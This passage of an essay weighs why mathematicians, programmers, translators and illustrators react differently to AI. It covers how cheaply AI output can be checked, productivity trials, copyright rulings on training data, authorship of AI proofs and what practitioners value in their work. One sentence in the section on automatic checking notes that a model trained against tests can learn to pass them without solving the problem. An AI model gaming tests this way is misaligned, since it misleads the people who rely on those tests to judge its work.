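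This was a small risk for the Riemann proof, because the hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had checked the wording. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two separate tools confirmed that Levent Alpöge's 17 million lines prove exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. One of them took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), while a person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months.

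Other theorems are much harder to state. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib contains. Someone has to read those lines to know whether a Lean proof actually proves the conjecture. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

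Checking ordinary mathematical research became easy during 2026. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports having probably been the worst student in a Lean course in autumn 2025. Even so, about ten hours of classes were enough for Taylor to judge later whether an AI had translated a paper's theorems into Lean correctly. Within a month of starting in February, Taylor and a collaborator had Lean versions of two of their joint papers. Taylor also uses Lean partway through a project. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Confirming each part as it is finished lets researchers take bigger risks with the next.

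Programmers rely mainly on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Suppose a shop's program should take 10 percent off every price, and the test checks that a 50-dollar item comes out at 45. A program that subtracts five dollars from every price would pass. A second test with a 200-dollar item would expose the error, but no list of tests covers every price, currency and typing error the program will encounter, whereas a Lean proof covers every case in its statement.

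Tests also miss faults unrelated to the answers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of well-known open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI models, without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests. Some were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, others broke another part of the program, and some didn't fix the problem at all.

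That half already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. When they reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68 percent. The AI models also had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest dates from 2025, so current models would probably do better. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems for comparing models, were so specific that they could reject a correct repair.

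### Translations, pictures and stories

No program can confirm that a translation is right. Someone who reads both languages has to compare the two texts, and a client who could do that would often not need a translator. Suppose a machine drops the word "not" from a clause in a lease. The sentence still reads smoothly, so a tenant who sees only the translation has no reason to doubt it. Using another program to translate the text back into the original language might reveal the missing word, but that program can make its own mistakes, and it may hide a clumsy phrase by turning it into a natural one.

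Clients can see at a glance that a hand in a picture has six fingers or that the dog is the wrong colour. There is no agreed test of whether the picture is any good, and two art directors may disagree. Stories have no agreed test either, and they take longer to check. Only someone who reads the whole manuscript will notice that a character who died in chapter 2 is alive in chapter 30.

Illustrators are a problem for the hypothesis. They are among the professionals most hostile to AI, even though obvious errors in pictures are about the easiest of all to detect. This is probably because their clients can detect the errors too. Easy checking makes AI more useful to whoever does the checking. A programmer who can test AI's code gets a better assistant, while a publisher who can see that an AI's cover is good enough may stop hiring illustrators. By the same reasoning, translators have some protection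 when their clients can't check a translation, as long as those clients care about mistakes.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Whether a fallible assistant saves time depends on how long its work takes to check and how often it is wrong. Suppose a task takes t minutes by hand. With AI, a person spends p minutes giving instructions and c minutes checking the result. A share q of the results is wrong, and the person then does the task by hand. If the check catches every error, the average time with AI is

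p + c + q × t,

so AI saves time only if p + c is less than (1 − q) × t. The table below shows the average for a task that takes 60 minutes by hand and 5 minutes to explain to the AI.

| Share of results that are wrong | Average time if checking takes 1 minute | Average time if checking takes 40 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 25% | 21 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 36 minutes | 75 minutes |
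| 90% | 60 minutes | 99 minutes |

An AI that is wrong half the time still saves 24 minutes per task if checking its result takes one minute. If checking takes 40 minutes, using the same AI adds 15 minutes per task, and it has to be right more than three quarters of the time to save any.

Quick checks also make it worthwhile to have the AI try again. If half the results are wrong and each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, the person needs two attempts on average. With the one-minute check, this takes an average of 12 minutes, compared with 36 if the person tries the AI once and redoes failures by hand. With the 40-minute check, retrying until the AI succeeds takes 90 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the task by hand after the first failure. A coding agent can run the tests itself, so it can make 50 attempts while the programmer is away.

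People can also skip the check. With a 10 percent error rate and a 40-minute check, skipping it saves time on average if an undetected error would take less than about seven and a half hours to fix. That might be sensible for a washing-machine manual but terrible for a lease. People are more tempted to skip the check when someone else would suffer from the mistake, as when a translation agency saves the time and a tenant signs the lease.

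Post-editing is almost all checking. Researchers measure its effort by the time it takes, by the number of keystrokes, or by pauses and eye movements that indicate how hard the translator is thinking. Keystrokes are the easiest to count, but they leave out most of the work, because a translator types nothing when comparing a page with its original and finding no errors.

The time that checking takes matters most for pay. If post-editing pays 40 percent less than translation, about the discount clients got in 2023, a page that used to take an hour has to take 36 minutes for hourly pay to stay the same. If reading the two texts side by side takes 30 minutes, only six are left for corrections. A translator can therefore earn less per hour than before, even when the machine draft contains very few mistakes.

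### Trials with programmers

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66 percent of programmers named AI output that is almost right as a frustration, more than named any other. The calculation would predict this. Programmers can reject nonsense within seconds, but a program with one wrong condition may seem to work for weeks, and finding the fault means understanding code they didn't write.

In 2025 METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI saves programmers time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and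 afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent.

The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A task that would take 100 minutes by hand took 119 minutes with AI, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Checking therefore explains only part of the slowdown. The developers also spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and sitting idle. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which makes sense because an expert who can make a change in ten minutes has little time to save.

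The developers' misjudgement complicates the hypothesis. If people who use a tool for many hours can't tell that it slows them down, their liking for it can't depend on how long checking actually takes. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may have mattered more to them than speed. Most kept using Cursor, the AI code editor the researchers provided.

The trial's results are now dated because the tools have changed so much. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18 percent less time and the new developers 4 percent less. The margins of error for both estimates include zero.

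The true saving was probably larger, because the developers avoided giving up AI where it helped most. In METR's surveys, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others didn't want to take part if they had to do half their work by hand, even for $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 in the first trial, so the lower rate may explain some refusals. Still, developers who turn down paid work to avoid programming by hand have accepted AI, whatever its error rate.

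*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the longest record of a whole company adopting AI. It covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of finished changes per engineer within a year, and after ten months the company had nearly reached it. Each developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing with practice. The gains were mostly in newer parts of the company's code and barely appeared in the oldest, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects.

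At one company, human reviewers did not keep up with the volume of code changes. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat. The automatic checks may have been good enough, or people may not have noticed the remaining faults yet. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on how much its developers could use.

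*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites less reassuring figures from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per change grew several times faster. Faros AI sells tools for measuring software teams, so it has some interest in finding problems. However, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar pattern, in which developers with AI write much more code but their software releases increase less. If checking is the slowest stage, writing code faster mainly increases the amount of code waiting to be checked.

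AI models keep getting faster to work with. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Their task was to make a program run faster, which anyone can check by timing the program, so the difference may be smaller in work where success is harder to measure.

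### How checking sped up the automation of mathematics

In autumn 2026, proofs were easier to check than ever before, but mathematicians were also more alarmed about AI than they had ever been. The hypothesis that easy checking is enough to make people welcome an assistant doesn't explain this, because it leaves out that companies can use the same check to build better AI.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is marked right or wrong, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Lean can mark proofs without a person checking each one. The *Leiden Declaration* warned in June that automatically checked proofs give AI developers "an effectively unlimited source of feedback", since computers can generate new problems as well as check the answers. Tests can mark programs in a similar way, but less reliably, because a model can learn to pass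 them without solving the problem.

Training a translation system in the same way would take far more human effort. If a bilingual reader needed ten minutes to mark each attempt, marking a million attempts would take more than 80 years of full-time work. Companies can have another AI do the marking, but it may overlook the same errors as the first.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models have made strong gains in code and mathematics but have weaker results where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

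AI can automate a profession's work even when the results can't be checked automatically. Machine translation was taking work from translators long before AI could prove a new theorem, and image generators were good enough to worry illustrators in 2022. AI could produce a usable contract translation or greeting card by imitating human examples, but it had to go beyond those examples to prove a new theorem. Automatic checking therefore helps explain why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics once it began to produce research, but it doesn't explain which professions lost work first.

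Money is another possible cause. AI companies chose famous mathematical problems as a showcase and spent heavily on solving them, and nobody knows how fast progress would have been with the same checks and a smaller budget. Automatic checking is also part of what attracted the companies to mathematics, so the two causes are hard to separate.

AI has also taken over much of the work of preparing proofs for checking. Buzzard was writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic announced in September that one of its models had finished one by a different route. Buzzard congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026), subtitled "Anthropic has beaten me to it". The theorem was the last on a well-known list of 100 challenges for proof assistants, which had stood for 20 years. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts write that they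 are generally optimistic about AI, but they worry about quality and say that a rush to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage.

Programmers' work is also fairly easy to check, and AI has automated a great deal of it too, but their mood has not fallen as much. Most of those surveyed in 2026 still viewed AI tools favourably. Easy checking seems to explain why people in both professions use AI so much, but their different feelings about it must have another cause.

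Young mathematicians may not get to decide who checks an AI's proof. Suppose a proof would take a professor an hour by hand. If the professor instead spends five minutes getting it from an AI and a student spends 40 minutes reading it, they save 15 minutes between them, but the professor saves 55 minutes and the student loses 40. One junior researcher, who resented becoming a "machine checker" for professors' AI-generated proofs, told Brandenberger and colleagues that AI was magnifying inequalities within academia, and couldn't see how the change could be enjoyable for people without permanent posts.

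Lean, a program that checks proofs, could take over some of this work. But many young mathematicians read proofs to learn how to find their own. One said an AI's proof is like a bridge between two mountain peaks, which you can cross knowing that every plank is solid, without ever touching the walls of the valley or learning why the bridge had to stand there.

A proof that nobody understands can hinder research as well as learning. Another respondent needed the results of a fully AI-generated paper to continue a project, but couldn't understand the statement of its main theorem. None of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly, and the project had been stalled for several weeks.

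## Whose work trained the systems and who gets the credit

A computer can confirm that an AI's proof is correct, but it can't identify whose ideas went into it. AI systems learned to produce proofs, novels and programs from the work of mathematicians, novelists and programmers, and now compete with them. Few earlier machines were developed from the work of the people they competed with. The inventors of the power loom had to understand weaving, but they didn't need a large collection of existing cloth. Translators were the first to face this kind of competition, because machine translation systems learned from human translations well before generative AI.

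The most detailed public account of how a company gathers training data comes from a lawsuit that three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, brought against Anthropic. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reports that the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it turned to buying printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Authors earn no royalty when someone resells a used book, so they often earned nothing from this lawful method either.

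Anthropic especially valued well-written books because its customers wanted Claude to write well. Judge William Alsup noted that the company could have trained its models without such books, but would have had to spend more, for instance on staff writers to write good examples. Without being asked, the books' authors had supplied something valuable to a product that helps other people compete with them.

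### What each profession expects in return for its work

Artists and writers sell copies of their work or permission to use it. An illustrator might license a picture for one book cover and charge again if the publisher wants it on a poster. Illustrators also show their pictures online to attract customers, which makes the pictures easy to collect. Many artists complain that AI companies neither asked permission nor paid. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein reanalysed answers from American artists, one of whom wrote that the companies have "no right to profit" from systems trained on copyrighted material. Another proposed a tax on anyone who uses AI art trained on artists' work, and a third was unsure but thought users should make some financial contribution.

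These artists want different things, and the 252 of them gave 37 different combinations of answers to questions about compensation. A tax would pay artists without letting them refuse the use of their work, but a right to refuse would do little for an artist who mainly needs the money. Jiang and colleagues found that artists' clients who discourage AI often do so because they worry about copyright or about keeping their own material confidential.

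Programmers give away a lot of code under certain conditions. The MIT licence lets anyone copy and change a program as long as they keep the author's copyright notice. The GNU General Public License adds that anyone who distributes a changed version must release its source code on the same terms. A programmer who chooses that licence gives up payment in exchange for other people's improvements. If a coding assistant reproduces the program without its notice and licence, someone has broken the agreement, even though the programmer has lost no sale. Programmers made this complaint when they sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 over Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Most professional programmers, however, write code that belongs to their employer, which may be one reason relatively few seem to feel personally wronged.

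Mathematicians let anyone use a theorem without permission or payment, but expect them to cite it. Citations, and recognition for having proved something first, help mathematicians get jobs and grants. Free copies of a paper do its author no harm, but an influential paper that uses its main idea without a citation might. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* therefore treats missing citations as a serious problem, and asks mathematicians to say in a paper when they can't find the source of an AI's idea. It also raises the issue of consent, objecting that companies exploited licences and access arrangements made without AI in mind.

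Commercial translators usually sell a text once and sign away their rights to it. The client or agency stores each sentence beside its original in a database called a translation memory, and often pays less when a new text contains matching sentences. So these translators were used to their past work lowering the price of their future work before AI companies found that paired sentences also make good training data. Without rights to their translations, they have less to withhold than artists do, so we expect them to complain more about rates than about consent. Literary translators often keep the copyright in their translations, so their position is much like that of other authors.

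These customs explain what people complain about better than how strongly they feel. Many mathematicians were still optimistic about AI when companies were already training models on mathematical papers, and their mood changed only after AI began to solve famous problems. The Chinese digital painters who answered the same questions every year grew much fonder of AI between 2022 and 2024, even as they became more concerned about copyright. People can evidently object to how a tool was made and still like using it. The grievance over training probably matters most to people whose work the tool also threatens.

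### What the courts have decided

In the US, the main question is whether training is "fair use", meaning copying that the law allows without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it someone copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use because its purpose was to generate new text rather than replace the books. He also ruled that scanning purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not.

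The authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that their case would have been different if Claude had done so. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* adds that Alsup declined to count two kinds of loss, competition from new works written with AI and the licence fees authors might have earned from training. These are probably the two losses that matter to most working writers.

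Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, of which authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the lawyers will receive just over $101 million. That leaves about $2,900 per book before other costs, or $1,450 for an author who splits it equally with a publisher. Some authors objected that the payment was too small, and others left the settlement to sue on their own.

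The settlement compensates authors for the piracy, so it doesn't set a price for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys a used paperback for four dollars can train on it without owing the author anything.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided a similar case, Kadrey v. Meta. Meta won too, but mainly because the authors had brought no useful evidence of what Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule* calls "market dilution", the harm done to original works by a flood of competing works that don't copy them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) quotes Chhabria's view that training on protected works without permission will be illegal "in many circumstances". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms,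 Inc*, Chhabria also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for training text would be bad for the public.

The two judges reached the same result but would probably disagree about the next case. Neither ruling binds other judges. To win on Chhabria's theory, a novelist must show that AI-written books reduce sales of their own books, which is harder than showing that freelance writers have lost contracts since ChatGPT appeared.

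Other cases test the customs of artists, programmers and musicians more directly.

| Case | What the court decided | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andersen v. Stability AI (artists, US) | In August 2024 the judge let the artists' main copyright claims against makers of image generators go ahead | Whether the training was fair use |
| Copilot class action (programmers, US) | In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim that Copilot unlawfully removes copyright notices, because the programmers hadn't shown that it produced identical copies, but let the claim for breach of licence continue | Whether the companies broke the licences; the programmers appealed over the need for identical copies |
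| Getty Images v. Stability AI (photo agency, England) | In November 2025 the judge ruled that the image model is not itself a copy of Getty's photos, but found that a few generated pictures with Getty's watermark infringed its trade marks | Whether training inside the UK would break copyright law, since Getty had dropped that claim |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (songwriters' royalty society, Germany) | In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that this was unlawful copying | Whether higher courts agree, and how the law treats training that leaves no memorised text |

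The courts disagree about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. The judge in London decided that Stability's model stored no photos. The Munich judges decided that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics, since simple requests could reproduce them. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised books, but ruled for the company on training, partly because its filters kept the copies from reaching users. Some of the disagreement may be due to the kinds of work involved, since the words of a famous song appear on the web many times, giving a model many chances to memorise them, while a typical agency photo appears far less often.

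Courts have been stricter when an AI does the same job as the work it learned from. In a Delaware case, Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal information, won a ruling against a company that had used its material to build a competing legal search tool. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thought that case differed from the one before him because the search tool didn't write anything new. But an illustrator could reasonably reply that an image generator also competes for customers with the people whose pictures it learned from.

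Governments have left most of these questions to the courts. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training is fair use and some isn't, and recommended letting a market for licences develop before Congress intervenes. The UK government proposed in 2024 to let companies train on any work unless its owner objected. After protests from artists and musicians, it said in March 2026 that it no longer preferred this option, but it did not choose another. The EU adopted a similar opt-out rule in 2019 for the automated analysis of texts and data. Since August 2025, its AI Act has also required companies that release general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these objections and to publish a summary of their training data.

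An opt-out rule works better for a large publisher than for an illustrator. If a fan reposts the illustrator's picture on a site that hasn't opted out, an AI company may collect it there. Opting out also doesn't remove the picture from models already trained on it.

Mathematicians get little help from copyright, which protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. If an AI learns a new technique from a paper and explains it in different words, that is probably legal, even if it doesn't name the author. Mathematicians set their own rules about credit, so they have to enforce them themselves.

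### Who is the author of an AI's proof?

The people named on an ordinary mathematics paper both found the argument and answer for its mistakes. An AI can find an argument but can't answer for it, so credit and responsibility no longer go to the same party. The Leiden drafters want both to stay with humans. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that the paper on the unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, explained that the whole company had made the result possible and that it would be wrong to single out the people who did the last part. Anthropic then announced its own, somewhat weaker, disproof of the same conjecture, and a reader of Computational Complexity remarked that mathematics now had "Claude" as an author.

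OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, argues that it would be misleading for a person to claim credit for an argument generated entirely by an AI system. The company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness, but claim no credit for the mathematics. Claiming credit could mislead a hiring committee, for example, since a candidate who signed ten such proofs would look far more able than the evidence warranted.

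Michael Harris, who helped draft the Leiden declaration, objects in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that OpenAI professes respect for the declaration while contradicting it. Harris also points to the Association for Computing Machinery, whose journals are important in theoretical computer science. It accepts only identifiable humans as authors and doesn't allow groups to sign collectively, so neither "OpenAI" nor "Claude" would qualify. But in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*, Harris calls decisions about who counts as an author political, and doesn't think the nature of authorship settles them.

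The main argument for human authorship is that somebody must answer for a paper. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Pennock also argues that scientists who use these systems must supervise them, disclose what the systems did and answer questions about the work. One of Harris's readers accepted this but still wanted to list an AI as co-author, with the human authors answering for its contribution. Another reader thought a company that takes credit for an AI's good results should also accept liability for the bad ones.

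OpenAI accepts responsibility for whether its proofs are correct, and it has withdrawn or repaired some that weren't. But a correct proof can still fail to cite the people whose ideas it uses. A commenter on Silicon Reckoner reported that the first of the ten results failed to cite a relevant earlier work. After the much larger October release, mathematicians set up a shared repository to revise the manuscripts. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, lists incomplete citations among the problems the repository is meant to fix. Volunteers are thus doing work that a human author would have had to do before publication.

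Even experts can struggle to tell how much an AI's proof depends on people's earlier work. An internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for several central problems in theoretical computer science, including finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. A computer scientist who helped write up the proof recognised the approach as one they had devised some years earlier but failed to make work. In 2022 and 2023 a doctoral student tried it with other ingredients, also without success, and left the attempts in unpublished notes. The computer scientist gave those notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models, and both overcame the first major obstacle within half an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts.

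If the notes had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 28 chance that the only two successes in eight runs were the two runs with notes. The test suggests that the approach in the notes was valuable and that people were close to the result. It doesn't show that the internal model took the idea from anyone. The notes were unpublished, so the model presumably arrived at the same approach from published work, as another researcher might have. In that case, a fair list of sources would include many papers but perhaps not the two people who had already tried it.

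Many mathematicians avoid the problem of authorship by signing their papers themselves and saying how they used AI. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that such acknowledgements rose from 4 percent of new papers in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. In August, 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from greater openness rather than greater use. A short statement of who had the idea, who wrote the proof and who checked it is more useful to readers than listing the AI as an author, though it can't show whose work an idea came from if the AI picked it up in training.

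Some mathematicians think the profession worries too much about credit. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to expand public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. Etingof and Gerovitch likewise expect the profession to abandon its "ownership culture". Abandoning it may be better for mathematics, but tenured professors can give up credit more easily than students can. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that when students at Caltech planned a contest in which teams would use AI to attack open problems, thousands of people signed a letter against it. They feared, among other things, that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads".

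### People also learn from others without paying

AI companies and their defenders reply that people also learn from others for free. A young novelist reads hundreds of novels, absorbs their style and then competes with their authors. If those authors could charge for their influence, the novelist could not afford to write. Alsup accepted the comparison. He found that readers may have to pay for their copy of a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to make them pay each time they remember it or draw on it in writing something new.

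Chhabria called the comparison an "inapt analogy" because a child who learns to write well from books becomes one more writer, whereas a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomed this answer. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* complains that Alsup barely explained why training differs so much from ordinary copying, beyond comparing the model to an aspiring writer.

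AI systems can be trained on far more books than a person could read. Someone who reads a book a week for 60 years finishes about 3,100 books, while Anthropic's pirated library held more than seven million copies, some of them duplicates. But this difference doesn't necessarily mean that AI companies owe authors proportionally more, since a person who reads ten times as much as their neighbour doesn't owe authors ten times as much for what they learned. Authors are hurt by how much the model can write afterwards. A model that learned only from old books and paid staff writers could flood the market just as badly if it wrote equally well, and novelists would still lose readers even though consent would no longer be an issue. Payment for training may be fair, but it can't by itself protect anyone's livelihood.

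Authors can still argue for payment without showing that they lost sales. If a company saves money by using their books instead of hiring writers, it has gained from the time they spent writing. The freelancers on Toloka earn an hourly rate for writing training texts, so companies do pay for this kind of material when they can't get it free. A human reader gains from books too, but doesn't normally turn them into a product sold to millions of people.

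The comparison with human learners also has different implications for each profession. Artists have always borrowed each other's styles without permission, so the comparison is strongest against an illustrator who objects only to imitation of a style. A programmer who copies licensed code must follow the licence, even when typing the code from memory. A mathematician may learn from any paper for free but must cite it when using its ideas. If AI is held to the same standard, it should provide the citations mathematicians are asking for.

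Artists and writers can also argue that they shared their work expecting people to look at it, and would have acted differently had they known about AI. But nobody can foresee every use of what they publish, and search engines also copied pictures and books without asking. US courts allowed much of that copying, partly because the search results helped people find the originals instead of replacing them. An illustrator whose picture appears in a search may gain a customer, but someone who gets a similar picture from an image generator has no reason to look for the illustrator and usually cannot find out who it was.

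## What practitioners want from the work besides the product

Many people do skilled work partly for its own sake. Payment or a citation would settle some complaints about AI, but neither would help a mathematician who wanted to personally solve a problem that AI has solved. People may resist a tool that takes over the part of their work they enjoy and welcome one that takes over the rest. An illustrator who loves drawing and hates paperwork would object to an image generator but happily let a chatbot write invoices.

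To test this hypothesis, we need evidence of what people enjoy about their work other than their complaints about AI. Otherwise we could say that illustrators refuse image generators because they love drawing, when their refusal is our only evidence that they love it.

### Answers, understanding and finding out for yourself

Mathematicians were discussing what they want from their work long before AI could do much of it. In a well-known 1994 essay, William Thurston argued that their job is to find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. Understanding AI retells an episode from Thurston's early career that shaped this view. Thurston quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, but was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind the proofs. Other mathematicians left the field, and research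 on foliations died out. Thurston had assumed that colleagues wanted to know the answers, but concluded that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding".

This is one person's account of one field. Colleagues may also have left because they expected Thurston to prove everything worth proving before they could. An AI that produces theorems quickly could lead mathematicians to leave a field for either reason.

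In a public lecture at the July 2026 congress, Terence Tao listed several reasons why mathematicians do research. For a long time they hardly needed to say which mattered most, because the goals were "aligned". Someone who solved a hard problem usually came to understand it and got to know the other people working on it. With AI, mathematicians can reach one goal at the expense of the others. Tao warned that they were very close to having a major result that computers had proved and checked but nobody could explain, and four months later they had the Riemann proof.

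Before AI, mathematicians nearly always got the answer and the understanding together, so outsiders couldn't tell from their behaviour which they wanted. Now that it is possible to get one without the other, mathematicians turn out to disagree about which matters more. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from people who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to people who mainly want to understand, and solve problems because that helps. The medallists' declaration calls problem-solving a tool for reaching understanding. Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, Gowers included, that they had the wrong temperament.

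Gowers does agree with the medallists that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. Gowers found that repeatedly taking differences also produces a constant row for other powers. This didn't prove the theorem, but it made later lessons on polynomials much easier to understand. A child who got the proof from an AI on the first day would have had no reason to play with the differences.

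Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more optimistic about a world full of answers. He imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any proof. Litt writes that mathematicians there would be "unbelievably excited" and would ask questions and work until they understood the replies. That seems right for people who want to understand, but someone who wants to be the first to prove a theorem could not do so there, because every theorem would already have a proof. Litt's library also has better guides than mathematicians have now, since the Riemann proof came without anyone who could explain it.

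A mathematician may want to have an answer, to understand it, or to have found it. An AI can supply the answer and perhaps help with understanding, but a mathematician can't discover what it has already told them. *Math, Beauty, and Ego* (A.T., 2026), an essay by a British undergraduate, argues that mathematics has always been as much about ego as about beauty, and that AI separates the two. One young mathematician in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues made a similar point, writing that people who quit because AI does mathematics better are being "logically inconsistent" if they also think mathematics has inherent beauty.

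Mathematicians may value beautiful results and still not want AI to find them, because beauty need not be their only reason for doing mathematics. One respondent had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to understand the solutions, but missed struggling with a problem, which they called "very fun and rewarding". Another had published papers that were essentially write-ups of AI-discovered proofs, and was not proud of them, though the results were nice and looked good on a CV.

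### What young mathematicians hand over

Young mathematicians use AI far more to search the literature than to write whole proofs, which fits the hypothesis fairly well. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 85 percent of those who described their use had AI search the literature, 68 percent had it look for errors, 54 percent had it prove specific results, and only 13 percent had it produce complete proofs.

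AI's abilities could also explain this pattern, since AI was good at searching before it was good at proving. But AI's limits don't explain the choice of one respondent, who suspects that AI could already solve entire research problems and deliberately doesn't ask it to, preferring to guide the proof and have AI fill in details.

The hypothesis also helps explain why the mood among mathematicians changed during 2026. Their reasons for liking mathematics presumably stayed much the same between May and October, while AI went from solving one well-known problem by itself to solving hundreds of open problems. The hypothesis doesn't explain why most young mathematicians who use AI in research dislike doing so, even though their most common use is literature search. Some use it mainly to keep up with competitors, and people can resent a tool they feel forced to use, even if they use it only for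 chores.

About 76 percent of respondents would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. This suggests that they want more from the work than the answer, but losing a publication to an AI would be enough to make someone without a permanent post unhappy. Asking tenured professors the same question would help separate the two reasons, since losing a paper does them less harm.

### Proof digestion as a career

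Tao divides the work on a theorem into generating a proof, verifying it, and digesting it so that the community understands it. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, explains why digestion is the hardest stage to automate. Generating and verifying a proof both help answer a clear question, whether the statement is true, whereas Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced".

AI can make digesting proofs harder as well as more urgent. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites Tao's observation that AI agents tend to write much longer proofs than a person would, and rarely find a way to reorganise them so that they are readable. If agents keep adding such proofs to a shared library, the library will grow faster than anyone can read it.

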